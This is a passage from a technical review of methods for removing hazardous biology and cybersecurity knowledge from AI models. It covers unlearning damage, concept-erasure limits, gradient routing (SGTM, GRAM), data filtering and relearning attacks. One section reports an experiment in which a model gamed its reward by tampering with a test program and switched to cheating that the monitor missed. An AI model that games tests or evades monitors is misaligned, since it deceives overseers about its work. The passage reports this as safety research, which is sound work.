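| WDR | about 1.3 times as much | same order, but within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear order |

The WGA result is the most convincing. WGA damaged the ordinary model most at every level of forgetting, and the six models fell into the same two groups as in the measurements of separation. The result also held for medicine, chemistry and environmental science, although WGA's training included no data from these fields to protect them.

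RMU's fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, because RMU did so little damage. Its effect on retained text was about a hundredth the size of WDR's, and the 20% model did as well as the well-separated ones. On adjacent fields, the differences were probably too small to detect. With WDR, the margins of error overlapped on retained text too. A weak effect of separation makes sense for WDR, since it doesn't use the biology text and pushes all the weights away from their original values, regardless of what they store.

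### What else the training changed

Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, because SGTM alters the whole course of training and may have changed other properties of the models. The most obvious one is localization, since SGTM gathers biology into a small set of weights. Gradient ascent on biology text would tend to change those weights most, even if nobody had identified them. The lower damage could come from the separated representations, the concentrated storage or both. Distinguishing these explanations would require models in which biology is well separated in activation space but scattered across the weights.

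The study also appears to have trained only one model at each level of SGTM (the five seeds were for unlearning), so small differences between models could be due to chance. The models have 254 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues, who used the same design, considered their models too small for WMDP to give meaningful results. The study therefore measures prediction loss, not whether a model can answer dangerous questions. It did not test relearning, so the biology may have been suppressed rather than removed.

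Still, this is the best evidence so far that a model's internal organisation affects collateral damage, because the text and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. It supports one part of the clustering idea, that removal does less harm when the target is far from everything else. But the researchers had to create much of that distance through special training, and the target was all of biology.

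### A limit from image generators

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) derive a lower limit on the damage caused by removing one of two overlapping concepts from a model that generates images from text. They studied attempts to make such models unable to draw one kind of object, such as horses, while still able to draw similar ones, such as donkeys. A model that no longer draws a horse on request may still draw one when asked for a jockey at a racetrack, so they require the erasure to work for every prompt.

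They define a concept's region as the set of activations, at one layer and one moment of the drawing process, from all prompts that produce a picture of it, plus a small margin. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the fraction of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts. It is 0 for an isolated concept and 1 for one that others cover completely. Their theorem states that

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

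Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the erased object still appears. $\gamma$ is the upper limit on the average distance the erasure moves the activations for other concepts. $L$ is the maximum rate at which the probability of drawing an object can change as the activations move.

Before erasure, prompts in the dog region produce dogs. Afterwards, they must do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If the probability changes by at most $L$ for each unit of movement, the activations must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The activations for puppy prompts in the same region must then move too.

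Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at about 0.174 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open image generator. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, activations in the target region must move by at least 5.5. They estimate $\kappa$ at 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles, so erasing dogs must move the activations for other concepts by an average of at least about 4.9, and erasing castles must move them by an average of at least about 1.5.

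The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The probability of drawing an object changes smoothly with the activations, with no sudden jumps.
- Successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance, and this also holds in the margin around it.
- Prompts for other concepts land in the shared part of the region at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the time.

Measurements on Stable Diffusion are consistent with the smoothness and minimum-movement assumptions. The assumption about where other prompts land is much less plausible. For dogs, it would mean that 89% of prompts for everything else, including cars and castles, fall in the dog region. It is more plausible if "everything else" means only close relatives such as puppies and Labradors. A weaker conclusion requires only that some other prompts land in the shared part. In that case, no method can erase the target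 perfectly without moving activations for other concepts.

The theorem also limits only how far an activation moves, not how much the output worsens. An activation for a puppy could move some distance and still produce a good picture of a puppy.

### Castles and dogs

The experiments partly fill this gap by measuring the pictures themselves. The clearest results come from STEREO, a method that trains against prompts designed to bring the erased object back. The table shows the model's success rate at drawing the target's neighbours after erasure, as a percentage of its original rate.

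| Erased concept | Estimated overlap ($\kappa$) | Neighbours kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |

After STEREO removed dogs, the model could draw almost no puppies or Labradors. After STEREO removed castles, the model kept about a third of its ability to draw fortresses, palaces and similar buildings. As the theory predicts, removing dogs damaged related concepts more than removing castles did, but STEREO is very destructive even when the overlap is low.

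Other methods better balanced suppressing the target with keeping its neighbours. TRUST suppressed 94% of direct requests and kept 76% of the neighbours, but none of the 13 methods averaged both more than 90% on suppression and more than 80% on neighbours. With SAeUron, one of the 13, which ablates SAE features while the model runs, the erased object still appeared for 28% of indirect prompts. It kept 59% of the neighbours on average, with large differences between concepts.

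Overlap explains less in a second set of targets. Wang and colleagues added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, with $\kappa$ between 0.37 and 0.83, and tested four methods. The average share of neighbours kept fell steadily as the overlap rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%, and the choice of method mattered far more.

Estimates of $\kappa$ also depend on the step of image generation at which it is measured. For castles, $\kappa$ is 0.77 at step 10 of 50 but 0.27 halfway through the process. The ranking of concepts by $\kappa$ is more stable than the values themselves, so $\kappa$ is better for comparing targets than for calculating an exact limit. The researchers could not estimate $\kappa$ reliably in FLUX, a newer generator, although one erasure method again damaged neighbours much more than unrelated objects.

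### How far this carries over to language models

The basic argument isn't specific to images. If a prompt about vaccines and a prompt about weapons produce nearly the same activations, an edit that affects one will probably affect the other. But nobody has shown that the assumptions hold in a language model, and Wang and colleagues did not test harmful content even in images.

Smoothness may be the weakest assumption. A hazardous answer consists of many tokens and can be partly right, unlike a classifier's decision about whether a picture contains a dog. Later layers may also react strongly to small differences between activations, which would make $L$ large and the limit too small to matter.

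*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer formal result, for models that combine language and images. It proves, under its own assumptions, that removing knowledge from a model's original training always removes some other knowledge too. Removing facts learned in later training need not cause any such loss, because a developer can return to the earlier weights. In the paper's experiments, the later knowledge collapsed within the first round of unlearning, while the original knowledge declined much more slowly. Hazardous biology is part of the original knowledge, so removing it would probably damage some other knowledge, but the proof gives no usable estimate of how much.

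Tests on text show a pattern like the one in images. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B unlearn 100 different sets of Wikipedia passages from ten topics. With both models and all three unlearning methods, accuracy fell most on the passages to be forgotten, less on other passages from the same topic and least on other topics. For example, when Llama unlearned by gradient ascent, its accuracy on questions about these three groups fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points.

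Before any unlearning, Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage from simple properties of the passages, such as how close the two sets of text were in meaning. For the Llama runs with gradient ascent, their best predictor explained about 71% of the variation on a topic that wasn't used to fit it. A developer could use these predictions to reject a risky forget set early. Hazardous virology would probably rank among the riskier choices, since the text closest to it is ordinary virology.

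## Training dangerous knowledge into removable modules

Wybitul and colleagues left SGTM's reserved biology weights in place, but the method's developers wanted to delete them. In the developers' December 2025 experiments, deletion left a small model about as bad at biology as one that had never read a biology article, though also noticeably worse at medicine and chemistry. A 2026 method called GRAM gives one model several removable modules, which a developer can switch on for some users and off for others.

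### Deleting biology from a Wikipedia model

The SGTM model had the same size and training text as Wybitul and colleagues' models. Its developers compared it with two models trained on filtered data. Weak filtering removed the articles labelled as biology, and strict filtering also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models got more training on the remaining subjects.

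Deleting weights can raise a model's loss for trivial reasons, for instance by making it give all biological terms too little probability. The developers therefore trained a small correction to the output probabilities before measuring the loss. They then converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% of the training compute. The table gives the penalties in percent, which should be high for biology and low elsewhere.

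| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filtering | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filtering | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM, biology weights deleted | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The negative values mean that the filtered models beat the ordinary one on general subjects, thanks to the extra reading.

The developers argue that SGTM offers the best trade-off, because at any given loss on the adjacent fields it had the highest loss on biology. Results from the finished models support this claim less strongly. SGTM kept much more medicine and chemistry than strict filtering did, but weak filtering kept far more than either and removed biology nearly as well. Some of SGTM's 38% penalty must also come from the missing biology, since a model that doesn't know what a cell membrane is will predict medical articles badly. These figures don't show how much of the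 penalty is that unavoidable loss and how much is damage to medicine proper.

### Missed labels and relearning

SGTM's main advantage over filtering appears when the labels are wrong. A filtered model learns normally from any dangerous text that the filter misses. With SGTM, the reserved weights absorb much of what the model learns from such text, and deleting those weights removes it.

The developers tested this by deleting the Spanish weights from models trained on English and Spanish stories. They varied how much of the Spanish was labelled and how much English was mislabelled as Spanish. SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering did unless all the Spanish was labelled, and its lead was largest when between 40% and 80% was labelled. In most cases, it also left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did. The labelling errors were random, which probably made the method look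 better than it would in practice. A real classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of text consistently, and the reserved weights might then never absorb them.

For the relearning test, the developers trained the Wikipedia models further on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the training steps each model needed to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model.

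| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens read (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

By this measure, SGTM's removal was about as durable as never having trained on biology, and seven times as durable as RMU's. The SGTM model's slightly weaker general knowledge might have slowed its recovery, so the developers also compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss. It still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. Its biology knowledge came back faster at first, which the developers took as a sign that deletion had removed part of that knowledge only superficially.

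A developer might want to keep the biology weights for trusted researchers and delete them for everyone else. The standard SGTM model is badly suited to this. Even with those weights in place, it had an 85% compute penalty on biology, because biology articles could change too little of the network during training. A looser version, which let those articles change some shared weights, cut the penalty to 30%, and deleting the biology weights still raised it to 88%.

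### A shared core and four modules

A vetted biosecurity laboratory may need advanced virology, while most other users don't. Filtering can meet both needs only if the developer trains a separate model for each combination of subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) aims to serve both kinds of user with one model.

Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each restricted subject to every MLP layer. The layer's output is

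$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the large shared part, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

Labels on the training text determine which parts of the model learn from it. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from such text, but in the main experiment the core learned from only half of these batches. The core always learns from general text, and a randomly chosen module is also active in a fifth of those batches so that the core works well whether modules are on or off.

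### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure everything against a reference model, an ordinary network trained on all the text. The compute ratio asks how far into its own training the reference model was when it predicted a subject equally well:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{steps the reference model needs to reach this model's loss}}{\text{steps in the reference model's whole training}}$$

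Suppose the reference model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers falls to 2.5 at step 6,000. Another model that finishes training with a virology loss of 2.5 has a compute ratio of 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer keeps and as low as possible for those removed. A ratio above 1 means the model finished with a lower loss than the reference model ever reached.

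Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later on, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the knowledge is gone. If loss fell in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, a model with that ratio would have a loss only 7% higher than the reference model's.

In a small test on children's stories, letting GRAM's core learn from restricted text helped with kept topics but weakened removal. When the core learned from none of this text, the ratio was 0.88 for kept topics and 0.69 for removed topics. When it learned from all of it, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. In one example, the model was asked to continue a story about a strange whirring noise outside a boy's house. It wrote about a small alien with its module for alien encounters on, and about tiny robots working in the fields with the module off.

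### Results for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main model has 800 million parameters and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of general web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted material came to about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects. For virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, it consisted of papers. The fourth subject was code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised or private software. Because the general text also included scientific papers in the same format, a module couldn't be useful just by learning what a paper looks like.

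The table gives average compute ratios over five configurations, one that removes every restricted subject and four that each keep one subject. The LoRA method trains a filtered model, then adds a small set of weights for each subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the restricted text as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after further training |
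|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering with a fifth of the training compute. MaxEnt seemed to remove the most knowledge, but a little further training restored nearly all of it, as it did for RMU in other studies. After the same training, the ratio rose by 0.09 for GRAM and 0.05 for filtering. The difference may come from knowledge left in GRAM's core, which had learned from half of the restricted batches.

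Roland and colleagues simulated a weak attacker, who had about half a million tokens of restricted text per subject, roughly 1.3% of the model's original training text on that subject, but could train on it up to 200 times. They expect that someone with much more text or computing power would recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

The results also varied widely between the removed subjects, which the average doesn't show. With only its virology module on, the model had ratios of 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity, according to Roland and colleagues' project page. The published averages imply a ratio of about 0.7 for virology when its own module is off. So the model lost nearly all of its Lisp, but on the other three subjects it matched a reference model that was two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through training.

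The general text explains most of this. It contained no Lisp files, but web pages and scientific papers contain plenty about viruses and computers. The LoRA model's core was never trained on the cybersecurity papers, but it still had a ratio of 0.72 on them with the cybersecurity weights off. So most of what GRAM failed to remove was probably knowledge the core would have learned from general text anyway, which turning off a module can't remove.

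The effect on neighbouring subjects is also unclear. The ratio for general text is an average over web pages, code and papers, with no separate figure for medicine or immunology. SGTM lost a good deal in both fields. A module also does not separate harmful virology from the rest, because it learns from everything labelled virology, including vaccine research. GRAM lets a developer decide who gets virology knowledge, which is a different and easier problem than removing only the dangerous part.

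GRAM's modules work together fairly well. With all four on, a combination that never occurred in training, the ratios for the restricted subjects were between 0.84 and 0.96, and the ratio for general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The four sets of LoRA weights interfered with one another much more, lowering the ratio for general text to 0.76. One GRAM run can therefore supply 16 usable combinations of subjects, whereas filtering would need 16 models.

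### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 400-million-parameter model after removing the labels from half of the training text. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM switched on every module for it and updated all the weights.

With all modules off, GRAM's ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The gap on the restricted subjects is the strongest argument for modules over filtering, because no developer can label trillions of tokens correctly. Absorption, as in SGTM, probably explains the gap, though nobody has tested that directly in GRAM.

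Further training shrank GRAM's advantage over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09. Roland and colleagues report that GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76 while filtering's stayed at 0.85, presumably because the filtered model already knew most of what the extra text could teach it. The labels were again missing at random, which probably made GRAM look better than it is.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

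To test whether the separation holds in larger models, the researchers trained GRAM at seven sizes, using more training text for larger models. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The table gives the ratios on the removed subjects for four of the sizes.

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering after further training | GRAM after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
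| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM's results stay close to those of filtering, and both fall further behind the reference model as model size increases. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small reference model uses the restricted papers mostly to learn general language, which the core can learn from other text, while a large one learns more of the subject itself.

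The evidence for resistance to further training is weaker than it appears, because the attacker had the same half a million tokens at every model size. That was about a fifth of the original text per subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest, so recovery was bound to look harder as the models grew.

The more serious limitation is that the ratio compares each model with a reference model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The risk of misuse depends on that absolute level. A very capable model with a ratio of 0.42 could have more dangerous knowledge than a small model with a ratio of 1.

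GRAM's ratio on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, was between 0.94 and 1.02 at every smaller size but jumped to 1.51 at 5 billion parameters. The cause was a change in the training code. In the smaller models, each module's updates got mixed with updates from general text, which weakened them, and the researchers compensated by showing the model restricted text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they fixed the mixing but kept the extra repetition. At 200 million parameters, the fix alone raised the ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, which supports this explanation. The jump is therefore not evidence that modules work better in larger models. The results at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters also come from a single run each.

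### Cybersecurity papers and hacking skill

The cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers about security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. One sentence the researchers use to illustrate its effect defines the success rate of attacks that make a classifier mislabel its inputs. With the module off, the model was worse at predicting words such as "attack" and "misclassify". This example shows a loss of knowledge about machine-learning research papers, which is quite different from knowledge of how to break into a network.

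An attacker mostly needs to read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it and write programs that exploit them. A model learns much of this from ordinary software, and GRAM's core was trained on 2.4 billion tokens of code, 60 times as much text as the cybersecurity module. Turning the module off leaves what the core learned in place. Even on the papers, the ratio only fell to 0.76. Performance on practical hacking tasks would probably fall even less, but nobody has run that test, and models of this size may be too weak for the results to mean much.

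A developer could also route exploit code and descriptions of real vulnerabilities into the module. The module would then match the dangerous skill more closely, but the same material teaches people to fix vulnerabilities, and the programming knowledge underlying the skill would stay in the core. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible with any method where dangerous and useful capabilities overlap a great deal. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same work, describes this as a deeper open problem that also affects filtering. GRAM has not been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic adds that "we're not sure it ever will be."

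### Models that already have modules

Many large language models already consist of modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If one expert handled only virology, a developer could delete that expert.

Experts don't divide the work neatly by subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that most perform narrow operations, such as completing word endings, although some in the middle and later layers resemble subject specialists. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) grouped by meaning the 20 SAE features that best predict when the router picks a given expert. An expert devoted to one subject would have a single group. Experts in gpt-oss-20b averaged 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. Lasy et al. suggest that unrelated topics share an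 expert because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. Training also rewards routers for using all experts equally, which spreads a long text on one subject over many of them.

Specialization by subject is clearer in the neurons inside the experts than in the experts themselves. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons of six models by how much they contribute on text about medicine, mathematics, code and other domains. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples from the same domain, and by 15% to 24% between two different domains. But only about 28% to 40% of a domain's top neurons were exclusive to it, and they were spread across experts that also serve other domains. Deleting whole experts would therefore be a crude way to remove knowledge of one subject.

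### Later training and relearned knowledge

Developers train a finished language model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this extra training would strengthen or weaken GRAM's separation. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In October 2026 Ward and colleagues used gradient routing during reinforcement learning to remove cheating from an 8-billion-parameter model. They gave the model arithmetic puzzles and a test program that it could tamper with. A monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat.

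When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to another method of cheating, which it used in about 26% of attempts. When they instead routed the detected cases into a removable set of weights, the model kept to the detectable method, cheating in up to 38% of attempts. After they deleted those weights, cheating fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training.

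Routing can thus work late in training, at least for a behavior the model is still learning. Virology is a harder target, because the model would already have learned it. Ward and colleagues also found only weak evidence of absorption. In their main experiment, the undetected forms of cheating may never have developed, because the detectable form already earned the reward. Deleting the removable weights can also remove useful skills, since ordinary training examples update those weights too.

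Even after a clean deletion, a model may be able to relearn the subject from its users. A commenter on the GRAM work asked whether removal would still help once models can learn continually or derive what they are missing. Roland and colleagues replied that it would, because a company running the model can watch for users who feed it large amounts of virology, and because the user would need computing power to have the model read all that text. This monitoring isn't possible when people can download the weights and run the model themselves.

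*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports a comparison in which models that had never been trained on a skill needed about 4 to 11 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned and then lost it, starting from the same level. That favours methods that keep knowledge out of the core from the beginning. But once the researchers returned all the withheld material, the untrained models needed only 2% to 3% of the tokens in the original training run, because they could rely largely on their general abilities.

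## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering keeps dangerous text away from the whole model, including its core. It is a useful comparison for the clustering idea because its success doesn't depend on how the model arranges its features. Developers still have to separate dangerous knowledge from benign knowledge, but they do this by sorting documents before training starts.

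A filtered model also comes close to the ideal that Triantafillou and colleagues set for unlearning, which is a model trained without any example of the unwanted concept. If a filtered model can still answer a dangerous question, it has probably read something the filter missed, guessed from the question's wording, or inferred the answer from benign text. In the last case, an unlearning method could hardly remove the answer without damaging the benign knowledge behind it.

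Much of the public evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web pages. Half of the last 50 billion came from more web pages, and the rest came mainly from scientific papers, Wikipedia and examples of questions and instructions.

### A word list and a classifier

The filters began with a list of suspicious terms. To build it, a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific keywords from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget text and then checked whether each keyword was relevant to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the filters treated any document with at least two of them as suspect.

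The strong filter discarded every suspect document, removing 8.4% of the web pages (about 35 million) and 9.4% of the documents in the final stage. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. In the final stage, it passed suspect documents to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, which cut the share removed to 5.0%. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so they didn't simply learn less overall.

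The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | WMDP biology, options visible | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The first column covers only the 868 questions without shortcuts. The second covers 1,076 questions in a harder format, where the model sees the question without the four possible answers. The answer to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as its choice. Guessing scores 25% in both columns.

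With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options visible, they kept between 50% and 58% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Visible options can help a model that doesn't know the fact, for instance by letting it use ordinary biology to rule some out. The study doesn't establish how much of the remaining margin comes from such reasoning and how much from text the filter missed. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model by about 2 points each, so unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain the low scores.

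The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. When the answer options were visible, the resulting model scored lower than the filtered models, which had never read the hazardous papers. Presumably, circuit breaking stops a model from using both what it learned from those papers and what it could guess or work out without them. An unlearned model with a WMDP score near chance may therefore have lost more than it should.

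### What else the filters removed

General scores barely changed, but they are weak evidence about the model's knowledge of biology. The researchers tested high school and college biology separately but left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap too much with WMDP. They claim no apparent loss only for abilities outside biology. By the study's measures, a filtered model that had lost ordinary virology would still count as a success.

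The discarded documents suggest it probably did lose some. Samples of what the weak filter removed in the final stage include papers on Crohn's disease, hepatitis B and transplant rejection, and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics. They also include a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an article about a cancelled basketball tournament. All had gone through both the word list and the classifier.

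On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The test set was full of biology papers and of web pages that already contained listed terms, so the error rate on ordinary web text, which the researchers did not measure, could be quite different. Flagging only the documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be hazardous would have removed 0.94% of the web pages, about a ninth of what the word list removed. The main experiments don't include a model trained with that narrower filter, so they don't show whether the broader one was necessary.

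The researchers chose to filter too much rather than too little, and they consider better classifiers a tractable engineering problem. They are surely right about text on basketball and oil prices. The hepatitis paper is harder because if a classifier labels it as medicine and keeps it, the model will learn virology from it.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

Filtering's clearest advantage is that it holds up under further training. The researchers trained the models on another 305 million tokens of WMDP's biology papers, for 10,000 steps. By their estimate, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. Further training on Wikipedia articles with no hazardous content quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. This would be expected if circuit breaking suppresses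 knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has little there to recover.

One attack, which altered the filtered models' activations directly, worked surprisingly well, but it raised scores only when the answer options were visible. The researchers suspect that the models had found general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Researchers who use such questions to study relearning could therefore mistake better test-taking for recovered knowledge.

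The resistance is also modest in absolute terms. The further training used less than 0.1% as many tokens as the original training, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think obtaining good text would be harder, given how much WMDP cost to make. This is probably a real obstacle for the most hazardous material, which is scarce, but much less of one for the published science around it.

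The researchers also tried to teach the models false information instead of just leaving them ignorant, but this failed. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests it raised scores for hazardous knowledge more often than it lowered them, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology taught the models to exploit clues in the questions.

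### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model can still use a fact that someone puts in its prompt. To test this, the researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, then gave the models the questions with and without the abstract. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Models with circuit breaking tended to fail even when given the abstract. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protected against more kinds of attack, though no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and a supplied abstract.

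The test is easy because Claude had instructions to write questions that a layperson could answer trivially from the abstract. A good score shows that a model can read, but it doesn't show that a filtered model could plan laboratory work from many papers. *Deep Ignorance* also points out that a person who can search for the passage can read it without the model's help. This is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a capable model that finds and combines many papers.

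A company that hosts a model could take advantage of the same weakness by keeping sensitive science in a separate database and letting the model access it only for trusted users. This would provide access control similar to GRAM's without any modules.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on an equal number of unfiltered documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points. Measured against the margin above chance, the reduction is

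$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%.$$

None of the benign tests showed a significant drop. They covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU. The chemistry and biology results are the most informative, because performance in those subjects fell the most when the researchers made the filter too aggressive.

So a developer can remove a small amount of hazardous knowledge without visibly hurting performance on school and college science. The unfiltered model scored only 33.7%, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and it kept two-thirds of its margin above chance after filtering. Chen and colleagues also chose the reported filter setting after measuring the trade-offs of a range of settings on these same tests, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. They did not test the effect of further training.

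Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on synthetic documents, using a score that combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they tried a two-step filter that used both. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data, which meant the filter had failed, whereas the small classifier worked on its own. Chen and colleagues suspect the two-step filter failed because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, which Sonnet had written by answering exam questions.

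Filters can also work on individual tokens rather than whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used this method to remove medicine from the training of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, filtered models needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount of medicine. The effect grew with model size, as it did when Roland and colleagues used filtering as the baseline for their modules. The loss of medical ability was far larger than the losses found in either WMDP study. However, the filter targeted all of medicine, which hardly anyone would want to remove from a model.

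### What developers say about released models

OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of 2025, with the same filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it used for GPT-4o, paying special attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half for these models.

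gpt-oss-120b matched Llama 4 Maverick's high score on WMDP biology even though OpenAI had filtered its training data. The filters left most of what WMDP measures. OpenAI may have targeted a narrower and more dangerous body of text than WMDP covers, in which case the benchmark can't show whether the filtering worked. A strong model may also work out many of the answers.

*Deep Ignorance* cites statements about filtering harmful content from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that none of them gave precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Without those details, we cannot estimate how much the filtering weakened these models in benign biology.

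Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities during training. The announcement does not describe the method or report any measured effect on those capabilities or on benign use. Anthropic avoided training the next model, Opus 4.8, on cybersecurity tasks, but still found it somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests with safeguards off.

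Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is the most informative case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company again avoided training the model on cybersecurity tasks, but that its cybersecurity skill still rose substantially because its general capabilities had improved. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which compares it with Claude Mythos 5, a model that is stronger at cybersecurity. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to take control of it.

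| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw (%) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80 |
| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit (%) | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 |
| Multi-stage attack challenges solved (%) | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 |

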